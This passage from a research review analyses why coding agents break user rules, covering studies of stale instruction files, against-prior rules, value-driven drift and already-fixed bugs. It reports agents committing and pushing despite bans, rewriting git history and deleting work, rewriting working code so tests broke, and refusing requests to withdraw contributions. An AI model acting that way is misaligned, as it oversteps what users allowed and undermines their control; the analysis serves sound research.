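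Xu and Wu (2026) show how much the ranking of sources can matter in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*. They built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file asked for one convention and the existing code used another, such as printing messages instead of logging them. Claude Code and Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line agent, each added a feature to every project. Each convention was in the file for some projects and in the code for others, so the models' own preferences could not explain the overall result. The agents' choices matched the outdated file 90.1% of the time and the code 4.2% of the time.

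In 79 of 80 runs, Claude Code's final reply pointed out the conflict between the file and the code, yet 86.2% of its choices in those runs followed the file. Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in only 2 of 80 runs. In 20 runs it changed working code to fit the file, which broke the project's tests 17 times. Xu and Wu attribute the agents' preference for the file to the model receiving it as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to rank tool output below instructions so that text hidden in a web page can't redirect them.

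They tested the explanation by adding one sentence to the user's instruction file, telling the agent to follow the existing code wherever code and documentation disagreed and to report each inconsistency. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and neither agent rewrote existing code. For Claude Code, the instruction to follow the code must have made most of the difference, because the agent had already been reporting the conflicts. For Codex CLI, the request to look for inconsistencies may also have helped.

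This experiment set an instruction against code, whereas an unwanted commit usually involves two conflicting instructions. The benchmark Harness-IF covers such conflicts, and Xu and Wu cite its finding that agents follow project files ahead of tool descriptions. But in some of McMillan's sessions, a second file directly contradicted the "// @tracked" rule by prohibiting such comments inside functions, and this made no detectable difference to compliance. To attribute a commit to a rival instruction in the prompt, an experimenter therefore has to show that the agent behaves differently without it.

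Deleting the rival line is the cleanest way to do this because it leaves the user's ban unchanged. If the agent is acting from habit, it should still ignore the ban after the deletion. If the line is in a system prompt that the experimenter can't edit, the next best option is to add a sentence saying that the user's wishes about git take precedence. That sentence also draws attention to the ban, so the experiment needs a control sentence that mentions the ban without saying which instruction takes precedence.

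The rival instruction may also come from the user. In the forum thread *Agent commits on its own without my express instruction*, a Cursor user had a rule that permission to commit covered only one commit, but the agent still made unauthorised commits. An agent could take an earlier "yes, commit that" as standing permission. In *Critical Bug Report*, by contrast, the agent committed and pushed a fix even though the user had not asked for any git operations and a stored memory prohibited commits unless the user asked for them. The user's instructions contain no obvious rival in that case, but the rest of the prompt might.

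### The rule against something the agent values

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, tested whether agents break a rule more readily when it conflicts with something they value. Each project's AGENTS.md file contained a rule that favoured one value over another. One rule favoured convenience and required the agent to write the passwords of test accounts directly into the code, while its reverse forbade this. The other two pairs of rules set the usefulness of data against privacy, and speed against security. The agent then received twelve feature requests in random order. In half the experiments, comments in the code argued against the rule, ranging from a colleague's tip to a warning about fines. GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 each went through every version ten times.

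GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 mostly drifted towards privacy and security, and seldom away from them. When GPT-5 mini was instructed to skip repeated security checks but comments encouraged them, it broke the rule more and more often, and by the ninth request it did so in every run. When it was instructed to leave personal data unmasked, it never broke the rule without the comments but nearly always did with them. Haiku 4.5 rarely broke a rule unless the comments encouraged it to, and even then it didn't do so in every pair. Under pressure, Grok instead drifted away from privacy, and sometimes told the user that it was exporting records without anonymising them.

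These results don't show weighing alone, because some of the comments were competing instructions. One told the agent not to add any hardcoded usernames, passwords or API keys to the file. The comments argued both ways, so the direction of the drift suggests that the models' own values also mattered, though a threat of fines may be more persuasive than a complaint about lost accuracy. The experiments without comments should show the models' values most clearly. In those, GPT-5 mini and Grok increasingly left out the passwords that the convenience rule required, but a second model that judged their intentions found no deliberate violations, so they may just have made mistakes.

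A model could also leave out passwords because training made this automatic, whatever the passwords protect. To test this, an experimenter could tell the agent that the test accounts no longer exist. An agent that was protecting the accounts should then follow the rule, while one acting from habit should keep leaving the passwords out. For commits, the experimenter would keep the ban and add that a backup already holds every edited file. An agent that was committing to keep the work safe should then stop. The experimenter could instead say that the machine will be wiped overnight, and an agent trying to keep the work safe should then commit more often, while one acting from habit should not change.

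Evidence on whether agents respond to consequences in this way is thin. SmarterArticles describes *AuthorizationBench*, a benchmark of everyday tasks in which four models did something the user had not authorised in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate was 17.9% when obvious harm followed and 20.8% when it did not, so any sensitivity to harm was slight. Longer reasoning had no reliable effect. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped less when it reasoned more and Claude Sonnet 5 overstepped more, but none of the twelve comparisons remained significant after statistical correction. If these unauthorised actions were mostly unthinking habits, we might expect more reasoning to reduce them. But the benchmark covers many kinds of action, and a general bias towards acting could raise the rate without any weighing of consequences.

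### A convention copied from people

Programmers commit their finished work, and a model can learn to do the same by imitation before any grader scores it. Luo and colleagues, for instance, trained their model on 8,000 successful agent sessions before the main stage of training.

Imitation and reward can also overlap. In Luo and colleagues' main training stage, the model imitates its own attempts that pass the tests, so training raises the probability of every token in them. Apart from an adjustment for length, this is the same update as rewarding each successful attempt with 1 and each failed one with 0. Reward can also teach human conventions directly. OpenAI (2025) says in a safety document for Codex that it used reinforcement learning to train codex-1 to produce code that "closely mirrors human style and PR [pull request] preferences".

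An experimenter can find out where a tendency to commit comes from by comparing checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, with the same tasks and harness and no instructions about git. If the earlier checkpoint already commits about as often as the later one, the tendency came from text or imitation. If it seldom commits, something in reinforcement learning produced the tendency, and the two-grader comparison can show whether rewarding commits was the cause. A routine may have both origins. In Du and colleagues' training run, the agent already reread edited files in most attempts at the start, and after reinforcement learning it did so in nearly all of them.

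Reinforcement learning could make commits less sensitive to their outcome without changing how often the agent commits, so each checkpoint should also take the devaluation test. A copy that is only told about the reward should show whether reading about it has the same effect as training. The earlier checkpoint may also solve fewer tasks and so reach the closing steps less often. To avoid this problem, the experimenter can give both checkpoints the same saved sessions, up to the point where the tests pass, and compare how likely each is to commit next. Half the sessions should come from each checkpoint, so that neither always continues the other's work.

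An agent that learned to commit code by imitating people may also do so regardless of the outcome. The behavior would then fail the devaluation test, as a rewarded habit does, and giving the agent reasons not to commit would be just as futile. It would not be a habit under the definition that requires a history of reward, but it might be under Miller's account, which requires only repetition.

### Which tests separate which explanations

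The table covers a case in which an agent made a commit despite being told not to. It lists what each explanation predicts will happen if the experimenter then changes one thing.

| Why the agent committed | Repeat the ban just before the commit | Delete the rival instruction | Make the commit useless | Use the checkpoint from before reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule was lost or had faded | Stops | Not applicable | Depends on its default | No clear prediction |
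| Another instruction won | May continue | Stops | Continues | No clear prediction |
| It valued something more than the rule | May continue | Not applicable | Stops | No clear prediction |
| It copied a human convention | May continue | Not applicable | Continues | Commits about as often |
| Reward created a habit | Stops only if a ban can hold the habit back | Not applicable | Continues | Commits less often, or responds more to uselessness |

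A copied convention and a rewarded habit are the hardest pair to tell apart, because doing so requires comparing the model's checkpoints. Most users and outside researchers have no access to a commercial model's earlier checkpoints. Even a developer who has them may get an unclear answer if the reward favoured human conventions.

It is also hard to tell whether an agent commits because a ban has lost its influence or because the agent has a habit that a ban can suppress, since a reminder stops the commit in both cases. Both may be true at once, with the habit reappearing as the ban fades. To detect the habit, the experimenter has to remove the ban and see whether the agent still makes useless commits.

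When text that gives an agent a reason to ignore an instruction also reads as an order, as some of Saebo and colleagues' comments did, it is hard to tell whether the agent is following a rival instruction or acting on its values. Stating only a fact, such as that the machine will be wiped overnight, avoids giving an order. But the agent might infer from that fact that the user would want a commit, and it would then act the same way as an agent that cares about the work itself.

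## Compliance with rules that oppose the agent's default

Most published studies of how coding agents handle instructions measure compliance, the share of written rules that an agent follows. A high score can be misleading because the agent might have done the same things without the rules.

Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, had agents fix bugs in open-source projects, some of which require contributors to run certain checks before submitting a change. GPT-5.5 ran at least one required check in 92% of runs, both when it had to find the rule itself and when the researchers copied the rule into AGENTS.md. GPT-5.3-Codex did so in 4% of runs when it had to find the rule and 8% when the rule was copied. Copying the rule made almost no difference to either model, so the scores with the rule in AGENTS.md don't show that GPT-5.5 obeys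 it and GPT-5.3-Codex ignores it. Across all the runs where agents had to find the rules themselves, including those with other kinds of rules, they opened the relevant policy file only 3.5% of the time, so these scores mostly reflect what each model does by default.

Researchers need against-prior rules to test whether an instruction can override a default. These rules require something other than what the agent would do unprompted. A ban on commits is against-prior for an agent that normally commits, but not for one that leaves its changes uncommitted.

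### How Harness-IF identifies defaults

Huang, Que and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-IF*, built a benchmark around this distinction. They wrote a library of 642 rules, starting from a survey of instruction files in public software projects. Each rule is narrow enough that the record of a run can show whether the agent followed it. They assembled 60 coding tasks with several user turns each and gave the agent 25 to 35 rules per task. The rules appeared in the system prompt, tool descriptions, project files, the user's messages, or skill descriptions, which tell an agent when and how to use a reusable procedure. Twelve models attempted every task three times, for 2,160 runs, and 256 rules received at least one pass or fail verdict.

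To find the defaults, Huang and colleagues ran tasks on nine models with the rule withheld. If at least five models behaved the same way, the researchers labelled the rule by whether it matched that behaviour, opposed it ("against-prior") or did neither. This labelled 287 rules, 170 of them against-prior. For most other rules, they kept the labels from their earlier curation of the library. In the final results, only 44% of the against-prior verdicts use labels based on observed behaviour. Another 47% use curated labels, and the origin of the labels for the remaining 9% is unknown.

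A label describes what most of the nine models do, so it can be wrong for a particular model. For instance, the rule about running checks matches GPT-5.5's default but opposes GPT-5.3-Codex's.

The two main scores are simple proportions. Let *z* be 1 if the agent passes a rule in a run and 0 if it fails, and leave out rules that the task gave it no occasion to follow or break. Then

accuracy = (sum of *z* over all verdicts) / (number of verdicts)

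against-prior accuracy = (sum of *z* over against-prior verdicts) / (number of against-prior verdicts)

Accuracy ranged from 72.1% to 85.9% across the twelve models, and against-prior accuracy from 66.1% to 78.6%. Every model did worse on the against-prior rules, by 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points (5.8 on average). This was still true of every model when Huang and colleagues kept only the observations on which all twelve had a clear pass or fail. They also calculated two variants of accuracy, one that drops cases in which every model did equally well and one that gives more weight to rules that separate strong models from weak ones. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest on all four measures.

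### Why the gap is nearer 12 points

The average gap of 5.8 points compares against-prior rules with all rules, including the against-prior ones themselves. This makes the difference look smaller than it is. Of the 37,616 verdicts, 19,449 concern against-prior rules, a share of 0.517. Overall accuracy is therefore

accuracy = 0.517 × (against-prior accuracy) + 0.483 × (accuracy on the other rules)

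Subtracting against-prior accuracy from both sides gives

5.81 = 0.483 × (accuracy on the other rules − against-prior accuracy)

so the gap between the two groups is 5.81 / 0.483, or about 12 points. On average, the models failed about 28% of the time on against-prior rules and 16% of the time on the others.

The last column of the table shows the same correction for some of the models, assuming that against-prior rules made up the same share of each model's verdicts.

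| Model | Accuracy | Against-prior accuracy | Reported gap | Approximate gap to the other rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.9% | 78.6% | 7.3 | 15 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 77.0% | 6.1 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.5% | 78.5% | 4.0 | 8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 78.8% | 75.2% | 3.6 | 7 |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 73.6% | 66.1% | 7.4 | 15 |

Opus 4.7 scored 3.4 points higher than Sonnet 4.6 overall but only 0.1 points higher on against-prior rules, which oppose the usual defaults. Nearly all of its lead came from the other rules, some of which it would probably have followed without being told.

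Even the corrected gap doesn't show that instructions have less influence on against-prior rules. Suppose an agent satisfies one rule 10% of the time unprompted and 72% when told to, and another rule 80% unprompted and 84% when told to (the unprompted rates are invented). The agent scores lower on the first rule, though the instruction changed its behaviour far more. Huang and colleagues report labels for the defaults but not how often the agents satisfied each rule without seeing it, so readers can't calculate how much each instruction changed the agents' behaviour. With those rates, readers could also use log-odds, as in the devaluation test, to separate a strong default from a weak instruction.

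An against-prior accuracy of 72% is also fairly high. The agents' defaults reduced compliance to some degree, but the agents still usually followed these rules, which by definition ask for things most models would not do unless told.

### Verdicts that depend on the judge

Another language model, GPT-5.2, judged compliance for most rules and was involved in about 87% of the verdicts. To see how much the choice of judge mattered, Huang and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rejudge a sample of 200 verdicts. Both judges gave a usable answer in 116 cases and agreed in 62.1% of them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.163. One model's pass rate fell by 40 points under the new judge, while two others' rose by 33. In an earlier comparison that used a slightly different scoring procedure, automatic and human verdicts agreed 69.0% of the time,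 with a kappa of 0.515.

With agreement this weak, the most reliable evidence comes from the 5,013 verdicts that a fixed program produced, for example by searching a file for a pattern or running a command. All twelve models again did worse on against-prior rules, and the average reported gap was 13.1 points, more than twice the reported gap in the full results. Only 977 of these verdicts, or 19.5%, concern against-prior rules, so the same correction gives 13.09 / 0.805, or about 16 points, compared with 12 in the full results. Part of that difference may come from the kinds of rules that a program can check. A lenient or inconsistent judge can't explain the gap in this subset, though the rules' labels could still be wrong.

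### Two instructions that cannot both win

A separate experiment in *Harness-IF* tested which source models follow when two instructions conflict. Huang and colleagues wrote four pairs of incompatible style rules and put the two rules in each pair in different places, such as the system prompt and a project file. In other runs they swapped the two rules, so that a model's preference for one rule would not be mistaken for a preference for its source. Nine older models completed 916 runs, and fixed programs scored the results.

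When instructions conflicted in Huang and colleagues' experiment, system prompts, project files and user messages tied for first place, ahead of tool descriptions, with skill descriptions last. Their estimates of each source's strength imply that a user's instruction would win about 87% of conflicts with a skill description and about 76% with a tool description, but only about 51% with a system prompt. Vendors rank the system prompt above the user, but on average neither had a clear advantage here. When the researchers analysed the nine models separately, only six showed the full ordering.

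This suggests that when a user bans commits but the system prompt asks for them, the agent could easily commit anyway, even without a habit of doing so. But the conflicts were about style, and a vendor may have trained its model specifically to follow system instructions about git.

### Workflow rules and prohibitions

The agents passed 76.0% of the 9,265 verdicts on workflow rules, close to the 77.6% for all rules. Individual models ranged from 71.0% to 84.1%. Workflow rules caused 26.3% of all failures, mainly because there were so many of them. *Harness-IF* does not report separate figures for git rules or for against-prior workflow rules, so its results don't show how well agents obey a ban on commits.

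Agents broke rules that forbid an action or set an upper limit 20.8% of the time, slightly less often than rules that require an action or set a minimum (23.8%). Huang and colleagues describe one failure similar to an unwanted commit, in which two agents wrote an extra documentation file despite an explicit ban, on a task that naturally invited an explanation.

Rules in the user's own messages had the lowest compliance rate, 54.5%. All of them opposed the agent's default, whereas other locations also had rules that did not, so the low rate does not show that agents pay less attention to users. The rate is still well below the average for rules that oppose the default, but the rules in user messages may have been harder to follow.

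### Written rules and real commits

In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) studied commits to real projects rather than the invented tasks used in benchmarks. They examined 6,541 commits by GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and Codex in 268 public repositories, and matched each one with the project's instruction file as it stood at the time. A language model extracted rules from those files, and another wrote a script to check each rule. After excluding rules that no script could check or that no commit could test, they had 2,053 left.

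On average, agents followed a rule in 59.8% of the commits it applied to. They followed 54.4% of the rules every time, 37.3% never, and only 8.3% some of the time. This split arises partly because the typical rule applied to only three commits, but even among rules that applied to at least five, agents followed 86.2% either always or never.

We would expect this pattern if defaults decided most outcomes, because an instruction file would seem to work perfectly where it matched what the agent already does and not at all elsewhere. However, faulty scripts could create the same pattern. Voria and colleagues inspected 94 scripts and found that 67 (71.3%) checked the right thing. The most common error was treating an example in the rule, such as a particular filename, as a requirement, which could make a script fail every commit. Many scripts also reported compliance whenever they found no evidence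 of a violation, so agents could appear to follow a rule every time even if they didn't. Voria and colleagues acknowledge that they never observed what an agent would have done without the rule, so they can't tell how much of the compliance comes from defaults.

Compliance averaged 34.0% in the category that includes commit formatting and branching, and agents never complied with at least half of its rules. Compliance was significantly lower than in three other categories, including code conventions, but the category contained only 50 rules. When Voria and colleagues required at least three applicable commits per rule, 14 rules remained, with average compliance of 25.0%, and the differences from the other categories were no longer statistically significant. Low compliance with git rules is therefore plausible but not well established.

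This method can't test whether agents obey a ban on commits, however many repositories it covers. An agent that obeys leaves no commit to find, and one that commits may have had permission that the repository doesn't record.

Voria and colleagues tentatively suggest that teams enforce workflow rules with tools such as commit hooks. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites some support for this from ContextCov, a system that turns the rules in AGENTS.md into checks outside the model. Compliance was 88.3% with the checks and 67.0% with the same rules in the prompt alone. Such checks change what ends up in the repository, but an agent may be as inclined to break the rules as before.

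### The same rule in four wordings

Agents with the same default can also differ in compliance. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues, 2026) adapted McMillan's rule about marking every new or changed function with the comment "# @tracked". Since agents don't write this comment unprompted, nearly all compliance must come from the instruction.

Tsuchida and colleagues wrote the rule in four ways and added one version at a time to the instruction files of 86 tasks from ten repositories. The first version was a direct order. The second also explained that an audit system uses the comment to find functions an agent has touched. The third began with the condition "If you add or modify a Python function", and the fourth prohibited adding or changing a function without the comment. The table gives the percentage of sessions in which every relevant function carried the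 comment.

| Model | Direct order | Order with a reason | Condition | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Changing only the wording of the rule lowered Sonnet 5's compliance from 71.6% to 17.3%. Someone who had tested only the prohibition might have concluded that the model had a strong habit of leaving functions unmarked. In all three models where wording made a significant difference, the conditional version led to lower compliance than either the direct order or the order with a reason. Giving a reason raised compliance in gpt-oss-120b but lowered it in Sonnet 5, so it isn't a reliable way to increase compliance.

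The two open models ran in a different harness from the Claude models, which may account for some of their low scores. Each style also had only one wording, so the results may depend on that wording. The prohibition, for example, used a double negative to request an addition ("Never add or modify a Python function without the comment"), so it is a poor guide to how agents respond to "do not commit". Tsuchida and colleagues tested no rules about git or workflow.

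Compliance also varied by task in McMillan's study, differing by 26.2 percentage points for the same rule between refactoring a page layout and building a new analytics page. If against-prior rules tend to come with harder tasks or less effective wording, some of the gap in *Harness-IF* could come from those differences rather than the agents' defaults. To rule this out, researchers would need to compare agents with opposite defaults using the same rule, wording and task.

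### What developers complained about in 20,574 sessions

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, collected logs of 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 repositories. Most sessions with an identified agent used Claude Code or Cursor. They used GPT-5.4 to find episodes in which an agent departed from what the developer wanted and the developer objected. A second pass removed claims that the log did not support, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two people reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

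In 38.3% of the complaints, the agent had broken an explicit constraint (49.5% for agents on the command line and 32.3% for those in a code editor). The study did not count the constraints that agents obeyed, so these figures don't measure how often agents break them. Some of the damage involved git. Agents committed work to the wrong branch and, in one of the worst cases, rewrote the project's history and deleted uncommitted work.

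Tang and colleagues also assigned each episode a cause. One cause, "default-driven override", applies when an agent follows its trained default or general good practice against the developer's stated preference. In one example, a developer asked for minimal code and the agent added checks for data that had already been validated. This cause accounts for only 2.4% of all episodes and 4.9% of the broken constraints.

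Those figures don't show that defaults are a rare cause. In 73.7% of the episodes with a broken constraint, the recorded cause was "instruction-following failure", which only means that the instruction was clear and nothing in the log explained why the agent ignored it. A habit would often get this label, since a log seldom shows that an action was the agent's default. The labels are also unreliable. GPT-5.4 matched the researchers' agreed cause in 72% of a sample, and the researchers had initially agreed with each other in 65%. One episode was labelled as an override although the developer had stated no preference about how to join commands. The agent had joined two commands with a symbol that the developer's version of PowerShell did not accept, and it separated them as soon as it learned of the error.

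Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of these episodes per user message fell, but broken constraints made up a growing share of them. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward correct code more than respect for constraints, because correctness is easier to measure. This would fit the argument that reward can strengthen a default when no training task forbids it. But the models, tools and users also changed over those months, and the logs don't record how developers trained the models.

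### Resistance without a known cause

*Harness-IF* shows that agents follow a rule less reliably when it opposes what models usually do. It doesn't show where these defaults come from, and Huang and colleagues say that their labels are not claims about training. A default could come from reward, from imitation of human programmers or from the harness's standing instructions, which usually remain when researchers withhold a rule. None of the studies compared a model before and after reinforcement learning.

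Yang and colleagues' experiment on contribution rules shows how hard it is to infer the cause of an agent's resistance from the resistance itself. After an agent broke a rule, the researchers sent it one message that quoted the rule and asked it to correct the submission. GPT-5.3-Codex, which had almost never run the required checks when the rule was only in a file, ran them in all 27 cases after this reminder. But when the rule banned contributions by AI and the message asked the agent to withdraw its work, GPT-5.5 kept its contribution in all 30 cases, and the other three agents withdrew theirs in only 13 of 87.

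Yang and colleagues suggest that training may never have rewarded agents for stopping, and propose testing this by training them with a reward for justified refusals. But the agents may have kept their contributions because they ranked the user's request above the project's policy, rather than out of habit. The original task was to fix a bug, and withdrawing the fix would have meant abandoning that task.

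These studies also never varied how useful an action was. The agents that wrote a forbidden documentation file may have expected the user to find it useful, or finishing a task may have triggered that step. Nobody told the agents that the file would be deleted unread, so both explanations fit the result equally well.

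## Steps that are removed, reordered or not needed

Compliance scores measure how often an agent follows its instructions, but not what it would do if the instructions described a different routine. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Plan to Action* by rewriting the plan in an agent's system prompt. SWE-agent, the harness they used, normally gives the model a four-step plan but does not enforce it. The steps are to navigate the code to find the fault, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch by running tests. The researchers ran four models with eight versions of the plan and analysed 21,120 trajectories, most of them on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

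One version removed the plan. Others left out reproduction, left out validation, moved reproduction after the patch, or repeated the standard plan every five steps. Two more each added a step, either running the project's existing tests or summarising the changes.

### Scoring a run against its plan

Suppose an agent with the standard plan reads some files, edits the code, runs the project's existing tests and stops. It has carried out two of the four planned steps, in the right order, and one kind of step that the plan does not mention. Liu and colleagues would give this run three scores:

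coverage = planned steps carried out / planned steps = 2/4 = 0.5

order = planned steps in the right relative order / planned steps = 2/4 = 0.5

fidelity = planned steps / (planned steps + other kinds of step) = 4/5 = 0.8

The overall score is the cube root of their product, here 0.58. Only the first occurrence of each step counts towards order, so an agent can return to an earlier step without losing points.

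Under the standard plan, solved runs by Devstral-small, a small coding model, had an average overall score of 0.92. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.83, DeepSeek-R1 0.76 and GPT-5 mini 0.75. A low score isn't necessarily a sign of rigidity. GPT-5 mini skipped reproduction often on easy tasks and less often on hard ones, and the coverage of its solved runs rose from 0.72 to 0.85. An agent that decides whether a step is worth doing would behave this way.

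### What the agents did with a different plan

The last column of the table gives the overall score of solved runs, first with the standard plan and then with reminders.

| Model | No plan | Reproduction left out | Reproduction moved after the patch | Plan repeated every five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | Mostly keeps all four steps in order | Often still reproduces the bug | Still reproduces it before patching | 0.92 to 0.92 |
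| GPT-5 mini | Keeps most steps, often without reproduction | Sometimes still reproduces it | Changes little, but solves fewer tasks | 0.75 to 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Mostly just navigates and patches | Almost never reproduces it | Often patches straight after navigating | 0.83 to 0.85 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Mostly just navigates and patches | Almost never reproduces it | Skips many steps | 0.76 to 0.71 |

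Devstral-small had the most persistent routine. When the plan put the patch before reproduction, its solved runs scored 0.99 for coverage and 0.75 for order. An agent that carries out all four steps but reproduces the bug first gets 0.75 for order, so nearly every solved run must have kept the old sequence. The score doesn't count repeated steps, so some of those runs may have reproduced the bug again after the patch, as the new plan required.

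The evidence about GPT-5 mini is weaker than Liu and colleagues suggest. When they left reproduction out of the plan, the model's fidelity was about 0.76, which they take as a sign that reproduction is part of its internal strategy. But GPT-5 mini also ran existing tests under the standard plan. One extra kind of step like this gives a fidelity of 4/5 = 0.80 with a four-step plan and 3/4 = 0.75 with a three-step plan, so the score could have fallen even if the model had stopped reproducing bugs entirely. Devstral-small's drop from 0.80 to 0.53 is too large to explain this way.

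The same arithmetic suggests that DeepSeek-V3 was more persistent than it seems. When the plan left out validation, its fidelity was 0.87 in solved runs and 0.84 in failed ones. If a run with an extra step scores 0.75 and any other run scores 1, about half to two thirds of its runs contained an extra step. The extra step was probably validation, since the model hardly ever left the standard plan.

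These experiments do not test for habit, because the omitted steps were still useful. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini solved noticeably fewer tasks when the plan left out reproduction, and GPT-5 mini did much worse without validation. Reproducing a bug before patching it confirms that the bug exists, which is a good reason to ignore the new order. Liu and colleagues conclude that agents override a poor sequence in favour of one that works better. The shorter plans also did not forbid the missing steps, so an agent that carried one out was not disobeying. In a contingency test, researchers would give the agent a reliable test that already reproduces the bug, tell it so, and see whether it still writes another.

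Reproducing the bug sometimes did harm. Across the four models, there were 31 cases in which a model consistently solved a task without a plan but not with the standard one. Liu and colleagues found that models following the plan had written faulty reproduction tests and kept trying to satisfy them, whereas without the plan they skipped reproduction and patched the code correctly. In these cases the instructions, rather than the agent's own routine, called for the unhelpful step.

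Reminding models of the plan barely changed the scores of three of them, so forgetting it was probably not the main reason they skipped steps. The reminders did raise the number of tasks that every model solved, perhaps because they kept the models out of irrelevant parts of the code. DeepSeek-R1's results are hard to interpret. The overall score of its failed runs fell from 0.72 to 0.42 with reminders, and under some of the other plans it often wrote tool calls in a format that the harness could not read, including on 349 tasks when the plan left out reproduction.

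Liu and colleagues attribute the persistent routines to workflows that the models learned in training. They did not compare checkpoints, so this is an inference from what the agents did without a plan. Devstral-small could have learned its sequence from reward or from example sessions. Some models may also have seen the benchmark's solutions in training, and an agent that remembers the answer has little need to reproduce the bug. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, so the table is a poor guide to how current agents respond to a changed plan.

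### A step that seldom changes the result

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) measures how much a workflow step contributes to success, a question Liu and colleagues' experiments leave open. The researchers ran several models on the same 500 tasks with their usual prompt and with one that either asked for or forbade new test files. In 1,363 cases, the agent changed its behaviour as instructed, and in 84.2% of these the final outcome stayed the same. No model's success rate changed significantly.

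The contingency, P(solved | new tests) − P(solved | no new tests), was apparently close to zero, meaning the agents solved tasks about as often without writing new tests as with them. They could still run existing tests or check their code in other ways, so this doesn't mean all testing is useless. Having these alternatives may partly explain why the result differs from that of Liu and colleagues, whose agents did worse when the plan left out reproduction.

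If new test files made as little difference during training, a reward for solving the task would have done little to reinforce writing them, and imitation would better explain why the agents do it. But these comparisons do not show that the agents ignore whether a step affects the outcome, because nobody told them that their test files seldom mattered. An engineer who didn't know this would reasonably keep writing them.

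### Bugs that someone has already fixed

The closest match to a contingency test is FixedBench, the benchmark of 200 already-fixed bugs by Gloaguen and colleagues. An agent edits code to get rid of a bug, but here the bug is gone whether or not it edits anything:

P(bug gone | edit) − P(bug gone | no edit) = 1 − 1 = 0

The agent has to discover for itself that the bug is already fixed. In the main version of the test, the correct fix is the latest commit in the project's history, and the agent can run the code to check that it works. Changes to tests, comments and documentation do not count as failures. Agents still often changed the working code, which Gloaguen and colleagues describe as a bias towards acting.

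They gave two of the models four different prompts. The table shows how often each made an unwanted change.

| What the agent read | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report alone | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| The report and a request to edit the code | 43.5% | 63.5% |
| The report and an instruction to reproduce the bug, then fix it | 34.5% | 52.5% |
| The report and an instruction to reproduce the bug, then fix it or leave the code alone | 19.5% | 11.5% |

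The instruction to reproduce the bug probably didn't help because it also required a fix, whatever the agent found. The version that helped included an explicit alternative: "If the issue is not present (anymore), report that and don't make changes."

ETH Zurich's SRI Lab, where the benchmark originated, had found the same pattern in an earlier experiment with different tasks. GPT-5.4 mini left the code unchanged in 24% of cases by default, in 30% when told to reproduce the bug first, and in 77% when also allowed to decline to make a change. The lab blames training that rewarded models for producing patches but never for concluding that none was needed. That explanation would fit the situation described earlier, in which no training task forbids a step, but the lab did not compare models before and after such training.

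In *Coding Agents Aren't Broken. The Instructions Are*, Doug Seven (2026) drew a different conclusion from the earlier experiment. He argues that "Fix this bug" implies there is something to fix, and that a junior engineer given the same request would probably change something too. In his view, the jump from 24% to 77% shows that the model could hold back but needed a request that allowed it to. He agrees that better training would help agents question a false premise, but thinks the lab underrates the role of the instructions.

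The later results partly support him, since a request to edit the code raised GPT-5.4 mini's unwanted changes from 39.5% to 63.5%. But both models also made many unwanted changes when given only the bug report. Sending a bug report to a coding agent may itself imply that the user wants a fix. The two explanations are compatible, because training on tasks that always need a patch could make a model treat every bug report as a request for one.

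Neither explanation requires a habit. An agent that edits because it thinks an empty patch will count as failure is acting for a result, even if it has misjudged what the user wants. The effect of the fourth prompt fits this reading but doesn't prove it, because "don't make changes" is also an order, which can suppress a habit. A better test would give the agent only a fact, such as that the maintainers close a report without a patch when the bug is already fixed.

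### Whether the agents knew

An agent can't ignore the fact that an edit is useless unless it knows that fact. Gloaguen and colleagues used a language model to label what happened in Sonnet 4.6's runs. Given only the bug report, the agent left the code unchanged in 130 runs and made unwanted edits in 70. In 90.8% of the runs without edits, it acknowledged that the bug had already been fixed, compared with only 25.7% (about 18) of the runs with edits. In the other 52 runs with edits, the agent may not have known that the bug was already fixed.

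Even those 18 runs are uncertain evidence, because the labels do not show whether the acknowledgement came before or after the edit. The agent may also have had another reason to edit. In 87.1% of the runs with unwanted edits, it fixed a problem that resembled the reported one but was not the same. The SRI Lab describes a session in which GLM-5 found that the reported bug was gone, imagined a different bug in unrelated code and committed a fix for it. That false belief would give an agent a reason to make the edit.

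More agents edited code they knew was already fixed when the prompt told them to reproduce the bug and then fix it. Sonnet 4.6 acknowledged the earlier fix in 159 of 200 runs but left the code alone in only 131, so in at least 28 runs it acknowledged the fix and still made an unwanted edit. When the prompt allowed it to leave the code alone, it acknowledged the fix in 162 runs and made no unwanted edits in 161. It recognised the fix about equally often under both prompts, so the difference came from what it did next, as we would expect if it was following the order to fix something.

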